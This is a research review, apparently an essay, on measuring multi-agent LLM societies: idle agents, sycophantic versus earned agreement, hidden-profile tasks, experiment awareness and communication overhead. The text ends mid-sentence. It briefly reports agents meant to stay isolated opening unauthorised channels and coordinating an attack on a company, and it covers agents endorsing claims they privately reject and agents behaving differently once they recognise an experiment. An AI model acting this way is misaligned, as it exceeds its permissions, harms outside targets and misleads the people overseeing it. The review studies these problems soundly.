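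These counts cover about 300 of the 1,620 runs. About half of those 300 succeeded, compared with about a fifth of all runs, so they may not be typical.

The researchers also point to partial scores. DeepSeek groups scored 88 per cent for partial correctness on the easiest tasks but solved only 62 per cent of them. On these tasks, however, the partial score is just the share of agents whose answer is close enough. If nine of ten agents are right, the group scores 90 per cent and still fails, perhaps because the tenth never received the data.

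DeepSeek agents sent an average of about 14 messages each in groups of 20 and in groups of 100, so too much talk doesn't seem to have been the problem in the largest groups. With 100 agents, that is roughly one message for every seven peers. Agents attempted some verification in more than 95 per cent of runs, whether or not the group succeeded, so a message about checking the answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

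### Do idle societies just lack a task?

All of these agents had a clear job, but agents in an open-ended society often don't. They might talk without acting because they have nothing they need to do together. Simon (2026), who has studied how people often improvise new ways to coordinate during disasters, makes a version of this argument in *The Crowd in the Machine*.

Simon contrasts the agents on Moltbook, which had no outside task and mostly ignored one another, with agents that faced a hard task and had a stake in the result. In July 2026, for example, several hundred OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated an attack on another company. He suggests that the important difference is whether agents are "at leisure or under duress", not whether someone designed their society or it emerged by itself.

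The idea is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two groups differed in their models, tools and instructions as well as their tasks. Simon reports that OpenAI attributes the agents' tendency to open unauthorised channels to their training in groups. The comparison is also subject to selection bias, because groups that coordinate an attack are more likely to make the news than groups that face an equally hard task and never get organised.

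In the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues that found Moltbook hollow, changing the agents' instructions made the site quieter but hardly any less hollow. Simon writes that even this study found that the hollowness goes away when the instructions change, so this supporting point is weaker than he suggests. He does acknowledge that his hypothesis is untested and that a proper test would have to vary the pressure on the agents.

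#### Failures with a clear task

Groups with a clear shared task can still fail, so the strongest version of the hypothesis, that such a task is enough to make a group work, is wrong. The pairs in Khatua and colleagues' study knew exactly which features they had to write, and the groups in Liu and colleagues' study had a question with one right answer that they could reach only by sharing data. Simon himself cites the Liu study as a reminder that pressure isn't sufficient.

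These results don't rule out the narrower claim that agents do nothing because they lack a task. The agents with programming and calculation tasks wrote code, shared numbers and submitted answers, but they failed because their work didn't fit together or because they stopped too early. A clear task may well get agents to act without making them good at coordinating.

Other cases count against even this version, though less decisively. The two agents in Anthropic's shop had sales targets but still spent nights discussing eternity. The agents in the GPT-5-mini town needed credits to stay alive, and all of them died within a week. An observer would say that both groups had something important to do, but it's less clear that their prompts and surroundings reminded them of it each time they had to choose an action.

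Ahn and colleagues noted a related weakness in 2024: their agents lacked robust drives such as survival and curiosity. Altera tried to give its agents one such drive. Yang told Mitchell that each agent had a boredom level, which rose whenever nothing interesting happened. Once the level passed a threshold, the controller received the message "You feel bored." This could get an idle agent to do something, but not necessarily what it had promised, so Bo might go fishing instead of fetching the planks.

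A fairer test would use two copies of a town, with the same agents and tools. In one, the agents would have to build a bridge before the river floods. In the other, they could do as they like. Researchers would list every promise of a specific action, such as bringing ten planks, and search the tool log for that action over the next twenty turns. If the missing-task explanation is right, agents should keep a much larger share of their promises in the town with the bridge task. If the share is about the same in both towns, the cause is more likely to be how agents remember their promises and choose their actions.

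## How can empty agreement be told from earned agreement?

Votes alone can't show whether agents have earned their agreement, so researchers need something to compare the votes with. They can ask each agent for its answer in private, predict from the agents' stated views how much they should agree, or work out what the group would have decided if every member had known all the facts. These comparisons detect different kinds of empty agreement, so an agent can pass one and fail another.

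### Two agents with the same agreement rate

Suppose a researcher privately asks two agents, Ana and Bo, whether they accept each of 100 false claims. A user then puts the same claims to them. Both agents endorse every claim they accepted in private, but Ana also endorses some that she rejected in private.

| | Ana | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Privately accepts | 40 | 64 |
| Privately rejects | 60 | 36 |
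| Endorses despite rejecting it in private | 24 | 0 |
| Endorses in total | 64 | 64 |

Two rates summarise this:

- *Agreement rate* = claims endorsed ÷ all claims. It is 64 per cent for both agents.
- *Stance-change rate* = claims endorsed despite private rejection ÷ all claims privately rejected. It is 24/60, or 40 per cent, for Ana and 0/36, or 0 per cent, for Bo.

The approval rate in the simulated towns has the same limitation as the agreement rate. The stance-change rate shows that Ana gives way and Bo doesn't, but it doesn't show that Bo is a better judge. He sincerely believes 64 false claims. A group of agents like Bo would agree honestly on a bad plan, and comparing their private and public answers wouldn't reveal a problem.

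### Private and public answers

Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) use both rates in *Too Polite to Disagree* and call the second stance-change sycophancy. They add a third, confident sycophancy, which replaces the yes-or-no answer with the probability that the model assigned to endorsing the claim. If two agents both decline to endorse a claim, but one was 45 per cent likely to endorse it and the other 5 per cent, they score 0.45 and 0.05, so the measure can pick out an agent that is close to giving way.

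Researchers can calculate the stance-change rate without knowing the right answer, because it requires only a private answer that differs from the claim. They can therefore use it for plans, unlike the definition in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. But an agent that changes its mind about a plan may have learned something, and researchers can't rule that out from the rate alone.

The study used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. In each trial, a user claimed that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice exam question was right. Each agent judged the claim alone, then read its peers' verdicts and judged it again over several rounds. The agents could write only "correct" or "incorrect", so they never exchanged reasons.

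Without help, the agents became less accurate as the discussion went on. In tests of single agents, a model's size was a poor predictor of whether it would give in. The largest Qwen model almost never endorsed a false claim, but the second largest was the most sycophantic of the six and endorsed half of the false claims about machine learning.

#### Telling agents who gives way

As a remedy, Kasprova and colleagues told each agent how sycophantic its peers were, using labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". They based the labels on 250 questions and tested them on 250 others from the same five subjects. They tried three ways of scoring a peer:

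- The *base* score measures how often the agent sides with a wrong user when no peers are present.
- The *discussion-based* score uses the agent's final answers in practice discussions.
- The *dynamic* score starts from the base score and rises by 0.2 whenever the agent switches to the user's side.

The simplest score, the base score, worked best, raising the accuracy of the majority's final answer by 10.5 percentage points. The smallest Llama model gained 22 points. Kasprova and colleagues also report on their conference poster that the group's sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8 points. The same labels raised accuracy by 14 points on 15 new subjects, so the gain doesn't depend on the original choice of subjects.

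It's less clear that the agents became better at judging claims. The user was wrong in every trial, so accuracy was just the rate of disagreement with the user, and an agent that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100 per cent. The labels also came with an explanation that a sycophantic agent was more likely to "validate the user's incorrect stance", which strongly hinted that the user was wrong. Random labels with similar wording also reduced sycophancy, though generally by less. So some of the improvement probably came from the warning and some from the information about peers.

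Testing the agents on true claims as well as false ones would show how much their judgement improved. Suppose a group endorses 30 of 100 false claims and 90 of 100 true ones, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. A warning then makes it reject ten more of each kind. Its accuracy on the false claims rises from 70 to 80 per cent. Its accuracy across all 200 claims is still 80 per cent, because the group has become more suspicious without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

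The private baseline also has a weakness. The model chose among four options in private but judged whether one option was correct in public. A model that tends to call any answer correct would seem to defer to the user even if it ignored them. Asking the same yes-or-no question without mentioning a user would distinguish this tendency from deference. Asking the private question twice would show how often the model changes its answer when nothing else has changed.

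Kasprova and colleagues say they measured yielding to a user rather than to peers, though the peers' verdicts clearly affected the result. They also report that the labels shifted influence from the small Llama models to the Qwen models. Their measure of influence credits every peer whose last verdict matches an agent's new one. If four peers answer "incorrect" and a fifth agent switches to "incorrect", all four get credit, so the measure can't show which of them influenced the switch. The agents also never saw their own previous verdicts, which must have made it harder for them to hold a position.

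#### Private answers in a longer simulation

Stopping agents to question them could change what they do next in a society that runs for days. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) avoids this by giving each of ten agents three channels: public talk, whispers to chosen agents, and a monologue that only the researcher can read. An automated facilitator put the group under growing social pressure for 16 turns. A researcher could use such a monologue to check whether Dee doubts the bridge site while endorsing it in public.

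Fukui's index of the gap between private and public behaviour combines a monologue ratio with scores for protective and sexual language, so it doesn't compare two statements about the same question. A monologue is also less private than it looks, because the agent writes it after reading everything the group has said. For a cleaner baseline, the researcher could question a copy of Dee that has her memories from before the meeting but didn't attend it.

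### Predicted and observed agreement

Agents often discuss matters of taste or policy, where nobody can score the answer as right or wrong. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, test such conversations by asking whether the agents agree more than their own stated views would predict. They proceed in four steps:

1. They give each agent a profile, such as a rural woman in her fifties with a college education. Some agents also get a political identity or an explicit opinion.
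2. They ask the agent to rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The nine statements range from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to claims about taxes and immigration.
3. They measure its openness with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it often second-guesses its choices after hearing another opinion.
4. They pair agents for a conversation, and another language model scores how far the two agree at the end, again from 1 to 5.

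Pairs with similar views agreed more than pairs with different views, and more open agents agreed more than stubborn ones, so the agents look consistent at first glance. But they almost never disagreed outright. In the detailed tests, which used Qwen2.5-7B, fewer than 1 per cent of conversations scored below 3, and even pairs with ratings of 1 and 5 averaged about 3.6.

Mooney and colleagues estimate that such opposed pairs should have averaged 1.8, assuming that opposed agents disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree. Like-minded pairs scored 5 in 37 per cent of conversations, 4 in 42 per cent and 3 in 21 per cent, for an average of 4.2. Swapping 5 with 1 and 4 with 2 gives an average of 1.8.

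That assumption is doubtful, because two people with opposite views on electric scooters may well have a friendly conversation and end up in the middle. The study has no human pairs to show how often this happens. Even if the right prediction were a neutral 3, the agents would still have agreed too much. The gap also remained when the researchers gave agents an identity that implied a firm position.

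The results on openness are stronger evidence that something is wrong, because they don't depend on the figure of 1.8. If opposed agents reach agreement by persuading each other, open-minded pairs should agree more than stubborn ones. Mooney and colleagues compared 28 combinations of openness with a baseline in which both agents were completely stubborn, and only 6 produced more agreement than the baseline. How easily the agents said they could be swayed did not predict agreement in the cases where it should have mattered most.

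Another result raises doubts about the scoring. Pairs of agents who both strongly disliked something scored 0.62 points lower on agreement than pairs who both strongly liked it. Mooney and colleagues conclude that agents treat negative views less consistently. But the judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and may have partly scored positive tone instead of agreement. If so, polite conversations between opponents would also have scored too high, and the true excess of agreement would be smaller than it seems. People could test this by scoring a sample of the conversations themselves.

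The researchers repeated their tests on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All seven passed the two basic tests, on similar views and on openness, but none passed the test based on the mirror-image assumption or the one comparing shared dislikes with shared likes.

The same approach could work in a simulated town. Suppose ten agents rate a proposal privately before a meeting, and six support it. If all ten then vote in favour, the researcher has to explain why the other four changed sides. They may have heard a good reason in the meeting, in which case their agreement was earned. To find out, the researcher has to know what information the agents had and whether it came up in the meeting.

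### Facts that only one member knows

A hidden-profile task controls what each member of a group knows. Together the members have enough facts to find the right answer, but no member has enough alone, and the facts they all share point to a wrong answer. As *Consilience* (2026) recounts, the social psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study how people pool what they know.

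Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted it for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one more fact:

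- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No single fact is decisive, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

If the leaders all choose East Town, anyone can check that their agreement is empty, because they had the facts to rule the town out. The agreement need not involve sycophancy, since each leader may have sincerely preferred East Town from the start. The stance-change rate could therefore be zero.

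Li and colleagues measure accuracy before the discussion, after it, and when each agent gets all the facts from the start. The third measurement, the full-information baseline, shows whether a group failed because the question was too hard or because its members didn't pool what they knew. The last column below gives the share of the possible improvement that discussion achieved, calculated as (after − before) ÷ (all facts − before).

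| Group | Before | After | With all the facts | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |

Across 15 models, groups scored an average of 30.1 per cent after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, while GPT-5 Nano did not benefit from discussion. Models that answered the questions well alone were not reliably good at pooling information. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

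People also found the tasks difficult. They did better than GPT-4.1 after discussion, even though they were worse at using the full set of facts. The human figures are rough because they come from only 24 groups of four, divided between the two conditions.

#### Did the agents fail to share or fail to understand?

Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups then got 92.6 per cent right and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups 98.2 per cent, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Having a separate agent summarise each round helped much less, giving scores of 24.1 and 71.3 per cent, presumably because a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned.

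The published baselines for these 18 tasks, 3.7 and 17.3 per cent, are strangely low, which makes the gains look enormous. GPT-4.1 groups scored 32.1 per cent on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0 per cent on all 65. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Disclosure is still a large improvement over the higher figures, so the conclusion holds, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

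A milder request, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, had less effect, raising accuracy on three tasks to only 46.7 per cent. The standard prompt also asked for replies of one or two sentences, which may have discouraged agents from mentioning facts that seemed unimportant. Each of the leaders' extra facts seems unimportant until someone mentions the fact that goes with it.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Silo-Bench*, where they attributed failures to agents not combining information they had already gathered. The difference in tasks may explain this. An agent that has to sort a divided list can tell that it needs its peers' numbers, but a village leader has no obvious reason to ask about a dam.

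Neither more discussion nor more agents reliably helped. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks rose from 10.8 per cent with 5 rounds to 23.3 per cent with 15, then fell to 13.3 per cent with 20. With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Groups of three scored 51.4 per cent and groups of seven 2.3 per cent, but the larger groups also had different tasks with more facts to combine.

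But quick agreement wasn't always a bad sign. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy roughly doubled, from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. The Gemini agents had been agreeing because they had found the right answer, so their lack of conflict was not a fault.

In a hidden-profile task, the researcher can also search the transcript for each fact. This would be the most useful part of the method to use in a simulated town. A researcher could let only Dee discover that the river bank is soft, and check whether the group hears about it before it votes on the bridge site. If Dee never mentions it, the vote is empty even if everyone sincerely supports the site.

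### Are the agents reacting to the experiment?

All these tests can mislead if the prompt pushes the agents towards the expected result, or if the agents recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) examines how common these problems are by checking 576 simulations from 350 papers against six principles. Many papers left out details, so each percentage covers only the simulations the researchers could assess.

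| Principle | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, and not to figures that the researcher made up | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
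| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations met all six criteria. To test awareness, the researchers showed each simulation's instructions to six recent models and asked what the simulation was meant to study. The models guessed correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases. They did so in about 84 per cent of cases for studies of conformity and peer influence, probably because textbooks describe many famous experiments of this kind.

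A model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while taking part in it. But in one of the simulations the researchers reran, agents mentioned the relevant theory in their reasoning before they acted. This could bias a test of conformity in either direction. An agent might follow the majority because that is the textbook result, or resist it to look independent.

The evidence on steering is weaker. The same six models flagged 50.6 per cent of prompts as steering the agents, but this is a rough estimate. Individual models ranged from 27 to 72 per cent. The models also agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to flag harmless personality descriptions.

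The researchers then reran five published experiments with the problems removed:

| Experiment | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Dropped an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Let agents work out relationships by talking, instead of listing them | Relationships that fit the theory fell from 61% to 34% |
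| Telephone game | Dropped an instruction to pass on messages accurately | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Following the herd | Replaced a count of other agents' answers with a discussion | The odds of changing an answer fell by about a third |
| Growth of a social network | Let agents meet by talking, instead of showing how many friends each had | The pattern stayed much the same |

The herd experiment bears most directly on empty agreement, but its result is ambiguous. Agents changed their answers less often in the rerun, and the researchers treat the original effect as largely an artefact. But the drop may have occurred simply because the majority was harder to see. An agent that reads "ten others chose A" gets a clearer signal than one that has to work out its peers' views from a discussion.

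*The PIMMUR Principles* is mainly about whether we can learn about people from simulations, and it exempts studies of how groups of machines behave in their own right. For example, a town of ten identical agents is a poor model of a human town, but that doesn't matter to someone who plans to deploy ten identical agents. Steering by the prompt and agents' awareness of the experiment still matter, because an agent may behave differently without those cues.

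Awareness seems to be a smaller problem in open-ended societies, where the models guessed the purpose in 25 per cent of cases, although the audit included only ten such simulations. Researchers can check for steering by deleting the suspect sentence and running the simulation again. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, they would delete the sentence about the user's incorrect stance.

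## How is progress measured against the amount of talk?

The most informative measure is how much more a group of agents achieves by communicating than the same agents would without communicating, on the same total budget. Success rates alone don't show whether talking helped, and a high message count can occur even when the agents get nothing done. Few studies relate success to the amount of communication. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that research on teams of coding agents has mostly examined communication and team size separately.

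| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final success | Tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted | Ignores partial progress |
| Milestones | Different milestones reached ÷ milestones defined in advance | Someone has to choose them, and a model often checks them |
| Change in world state | Distance from the goal at the start − distance at the end | Needs a goal that allows such a distance |
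| Communication overhead | Tokens spent on messages ÷ all tokens | Counts useful and useless talk alike |
| Message redundancy | Average similarity between messages | Can't tell repetition from a useful confirmation |
| Gain over silence | Progress with talk − progress without it, at equal cost | Needs extra runs |

Final success is the hardest measure to dispute, but a group that laid 39 of 40 planks scores the same as a group that laid none. Measuring milestones and changes in the world counts partial work too. Researchers should count net change, though, since the rival bridge builders who laid 45 planks and removed 45 made no progress.

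### Milestones and conversation scores

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) scored both progress and communication. In four of its six scenarios, the agents shared a goal: writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database errors or writing software. In the other two, bargaining and the party game Werewolf, some agents had conflicting goals.

A language model watched each run and recorded which milestones the group had reached and which agents had contributed. If there are N agents and M milestones, and agent j contributed to nⱼ of them, the milestone score is:

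KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

Zhu and colleagues' score is the average share of milestones credited to each agent, which can differ from the share the group completed. Suppose four agents finish all 40 milestones, with one agent working on each. They score 40/160, or 25 per cent. If another group of four finishes only 16, but the scoring model credits all four agents with each one, that group scores 64/160, or 40 per cent. The formula therefore favours groups in which everyone seems to take part in everything. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as research teams grew from one agent to seven, and the formula could account for part of that fall.

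A model also rated each group's communication and planning on five-point scales. A group that didn't communicate got zero for communication. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20. The table compares it with a separate score for the finished work in two of the scenarios.

| Model | Minecraft: work | Minecraft: coordination | Software: work | Software: coordination |
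|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.60 | 61.50 | 65.10 | 66.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.21 | 75.00 | 62.10 | 67.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.12 | 54.40 | 59.90 | 67.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.15 | 69.00 | 56.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.05 | 63.60 | 55.50 | 76.20 |

In Minecraft, the agents with the best coordination score built almost nothing. In software, ranking the five models by coordination score gives the exact reverse of ranking them by their code. Five models are too few to conclude that good conversation harms code, but a high coordination score clearly isn't evidence of progress.

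Zhu and colleagues nevertheless call the coordination score a good indicator, because they count three scenarios in which the same model leads on both scores. Their table shows only two, bargaining and Werewolf. The best-coordinated agents did not do the best work in any of the four scenarios with a shared goal.

They checked the model's ratings against those of six people, who rated 60 Werewolf tasks. The paper gives the largest difference in average communication scores as 0.38 points, but the figures for GPT-4o mini differ by 0.61. A more basic limit is that the people had the same inputs as the model, so close agreement would show only that both judged the conversation alike, not that it led to anything.

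Even a measure of outcomes can credit agents for something they did not cause. In one version of Werewolf, the villagers earned a point if the seer, an important ally, was still alive at the end of the day. They earned it even if they had done nothing and the werewolves had attacked someone else. To measure the villagers' contribution, a researcher would need to know how often the seer survives without their help.

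### What counts as overhead?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models and six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *independent* agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them;
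- *decentralised* agents all exchange messages with one another;
- *centralised* agents exchange messages only with a coordinator;
- *hybrid* teams have a coordinator and some messages between peers.

Their main measures are:

- Overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) ÷ single agent's turns
- Message density = messages between agents ÷ turns
- Redundancy = average similarity of the agents' outputs, calculated from embeddings
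- Efficiency = success rate ÷ (team's turns ÷ single agent's turns)
- Error amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
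| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |

The paper at one point describes overhead as the number of messages exchanged, but the formula counts every extra turn. Independent agents sent no messages and still had an overhead of 58 per cent. Multiplying turns by message density gives about 11 messages per task for each of the three structures that communicated. The hybrid teams' overhead, at 515 per cent, was almost twice that of the other two, but they didn't send more messages. Overhead therefore doesn't measure how much agents talk.

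The redundancy figures also need a baseline. Agents that never communicated scored 0.48, about the same as agents that talked constantly. Most of the similarity must therefore come from giving similar models the same task. To find out whether talk makes agents repeat one another, researchers should look at the difference from this silent level. (Kim and colleagues elsewhere define redundancy as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed, which is a different quantity.)

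The study reports an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures come from a separate version of the measure, which uses the tokens in each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By the table's success rates, independent agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and the single agent on 53.4 per cent, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often, not 17 times.

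Kim and colleagues also fit a curve relating success S to message density c:

S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

The researchers conclude that performance levels off at around 0.39 messages per turn. The evidence is weak, because they used a single message density for all of a structure's tasks. The curve is therefore based on three densities, and the effect of messages can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the structures. The curve also predicts 33 per cent success for hybrid teams, which achieved 45 per cent.

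Overhead, density and redundancy didn't help much in predicting success either. A formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 per cent of the variation in runs held back for testing. The full formula, with all the coordination measures and their interactions, explained 37.3 per cent. The study's most robust finding was that a second agent helps less when one agent already does well, and that the benefit tends to disappear once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time.

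Counting messages is more useful for predicting cost than for measuring progress. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding agents, the number of messages grew in proportion to team size to the power of 1.92 on a task where each step depended on the one before, so doubling the team would multiply the messages by about 3.8. The messages also got shorter as teams grew, so token use rose more slowly. But the researchers didn't record the content of the messages, so they couldn't tell a warning about a bug from a thank-you.

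### Repeated messages and unnecessary paths

Researchers have to look at the content of messages to judge what they add. *GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this for small models solving maths problems. One agent analysed the problem, one wrote code, one did the maths, and one deliberately proposed plausible wrong solutions. After they had communicated for two rounds, a fifth agent gave the final answer.

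The Information Diversity Score averages how different the agents' responses are:

IDS = Σ wᵢⱼ(1 − simᵢⱼ) / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here simᵢⱼ is the similarity of the responses of agents i and j, based half on the words they use and half on embeddings of their meaning. The weight wᵢⱼ is higher for agents with more direct links. A score near 0 means connected agents give nearly identical responses.

The other measure follows each path that information could take from agent to agent:

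Unnecessary Path Ratio = 1 − (necessary paths ÷ all paths)

Lee and colleagues used these measures to compare ways of choosing which agents can read one another's output. With Qwen2.5-7B on the maths set GSM8K, a fully connected group got 85.6 per cent right, and a group with links chosen by the G-Designer method got 87.4 per cent. Their diversity scores were 0.39 and 0.44, but 40 per cent of paths were unnecessary in the first group and 8 per cent in the second. Lee and colleagues rightly conclude that groups with similar accuracy can work very differently.

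The path ratio is less clearly a measure of waste. A path counts as necessary if at least half of the agents on it gave the correct answer. Three agents who copy a correct answer from one another therefore form a necessary path, while an agent who spots a mistake but gives no answer counts as wrong. The ratio mostly shows how often the agents were right, and the agent told to propose wrong solutions raises it. The ratio also can't be used for a plan or any other task without a known answer.

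The diversity score can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, but greater diversity isn't necessarily more useful. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the most diverse group scored 0.52 and got 67.3 per cent right, while the least diverse scored 0.32 and got 83.9 per cent right.

Other redundancy measures have the same problem even when they detect repetition well. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five experts compared pairs of idea collections, and the Vendi score, which Kong and colleagues used on long conversations, picked the more varied collection in 87 per cent of cases. *MASCOT* (2026) uses a classifier to check whether one agent's message logically implies another's, and treats a high rate of implication as a sign of restatement or sycophancy. If Ana has said that the bank is firm and 40 planks are ready, her message implies Bo's later message that the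 bank is firm. But Bo's message would be valuable if he had just tested the bank himself, and comparing the two texts can't show whether he did.

*ForestBench* (2026) compares the structure of a whole collaboration with reference examples instead. It turns a run into a graph of roles and links and calculates:

similarity = 0.4 × match of roles + 0.4 × match of links + 0.2 × match of size

Each reference has a quality score based on verified correctness, simplicity and the number of tokens used. Once the graph exists, the calculation doesn't need a model as judge, so a confident claim of success can't affect it at that stage. However, the method requires someone to already have good examples of how to do the task.

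### Comparing talk with silence

None of these measures shows what the agents would have achieved without talking. To find out, researchers need a no-communication baseline, in which the same agents do the same task with the same total budget but can't message one another. The agents should be free to use the tokens they save by not messaging for further action.

Kim and colleagues' independent teams are close to this. The table compares them with decentralised teams on five benchmarks. Some of the figures for the independent teams were estimated from published percentages.

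| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Gain over silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 60.9% | 6 points |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% | 14 points |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17% | 33.2% | 16 points |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% | 10 points |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44% | 49.4% | 5 points |

In financial analysis, which Kim and colleagues present as the main success of coordination, most of the benefit came from having several agents look for information at once. Decentralised teams beat the single agent by 26 points, but independent agents beat it by about 20 without exchanging a message.

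In crafting, by contrast, talking helped more than on any other task, yet the teams still did far worse than one agent. A single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third craft the item. The messages partly repaired a problem that dividing the work had created. Researchers therefore need two comparisons, one with a silent team and one with a single agent that has the whole budget.

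These gains probably overstate the benefit of talk. The independent teams' outputs were only joined together, and a simple vote might have done better, as it did in Choi and colleagues' debates. The token budgets may also have differed. The paper reports that all systems used about the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. But it also reports that a single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a hybrid team, although their success rates were almost equal. These figures are inconsistent if they count the same tokens.

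The result also depends on the task. In *CooperBench*, pairs of programmers who could message each other did about as well as pairs who couldn't.

Newer benchmarks account for token use more carefully. *MAC-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent with four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks. Each task has a limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, which applies to every system and covers all model calls, including internal ones. Systems can still use different amounts within the same limit, so researchers should report how many tokens each one used. *MAC-Bench* also runs each system only once per task with each model, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

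In *Beyond Task Success*, two agents cook together in a game. In some kitchens, either agent can finish the job alone, so cooperation is worthwhile only if it saves effort. The agents often succeeded while duplicating actions and fulfilling each other's requests late or not at all, problems that a success rate would not have shown.

Removing the message tool is not enough to create a silent baseline in a simulated society, because agents can still leave notes in shared files or write on a billboard. Blocking those channels too may remove the agents' record of the work. Either way, researchers should state which channels stayed open. They should also delete any instruction to consult the other agents, so that the silent group doesn't waste turns trying.

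### A worked example

Suppose three groups of agents each get one million tokens and a list of 40 milestones. One group can't talk, one spends 10 per cent of its tokens on messages, and one spends 70 per cent.

| | Silent | 10% talk | 70% talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones finished | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Tokens left for action | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 300,000 |
| Milestones per million action tokens | 10 | 17.8 | 36.7 |
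| Milestones per million total tokens | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Gain over silence | – | +6 | +1 |
| Gain per 100,000 tokens of talk | – | 6 | 0.14 |

Dividing milestones by the tokens spent on action ranks the most talkative group first, because the ratio leaves out the tokens spent on talk. The ratio is also easy to inflate. If action tokens are measured as a share of the budget, a group that spent 99 per cent of its budget talking and finished one milestone would score 100.

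Dividing milestones by total tokens ranks the moderate group first and the talkative group barely ahead of the silent one. Subtracting the silent group's result from the other two shows how much the talk added. The moderate group reached six more milestones with 100,000 tokens of talk, and the talkative group reached one more with 700,000.

The extra milestone might be due to chance. If single runs of each group vary with a standard deviation of about three milestones, and the researchers run each group five times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.9. With that much error, chance could easily produce a gain of one milestone but would rarely produce a gain of six.

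### Labelling what went wrong

The gain over silence shows whether talk paid off but not why it failed to. For that, researchers read the transcripts and label the failures, most often with the MAST scheme, whose fourteen types fall into three categories:

- *system design*, which includes repeated steps and not knowing when to stop;
- *inter-agent misalignment*, which includes ignoring or withholding information;
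- *task verification*, which includes stopping too early and checking results badly or not at all.

The first version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* attributed 37 per cent of failures to system design and 31 per cent to each of the other categories.

Cemri and colleagues measured the agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa:

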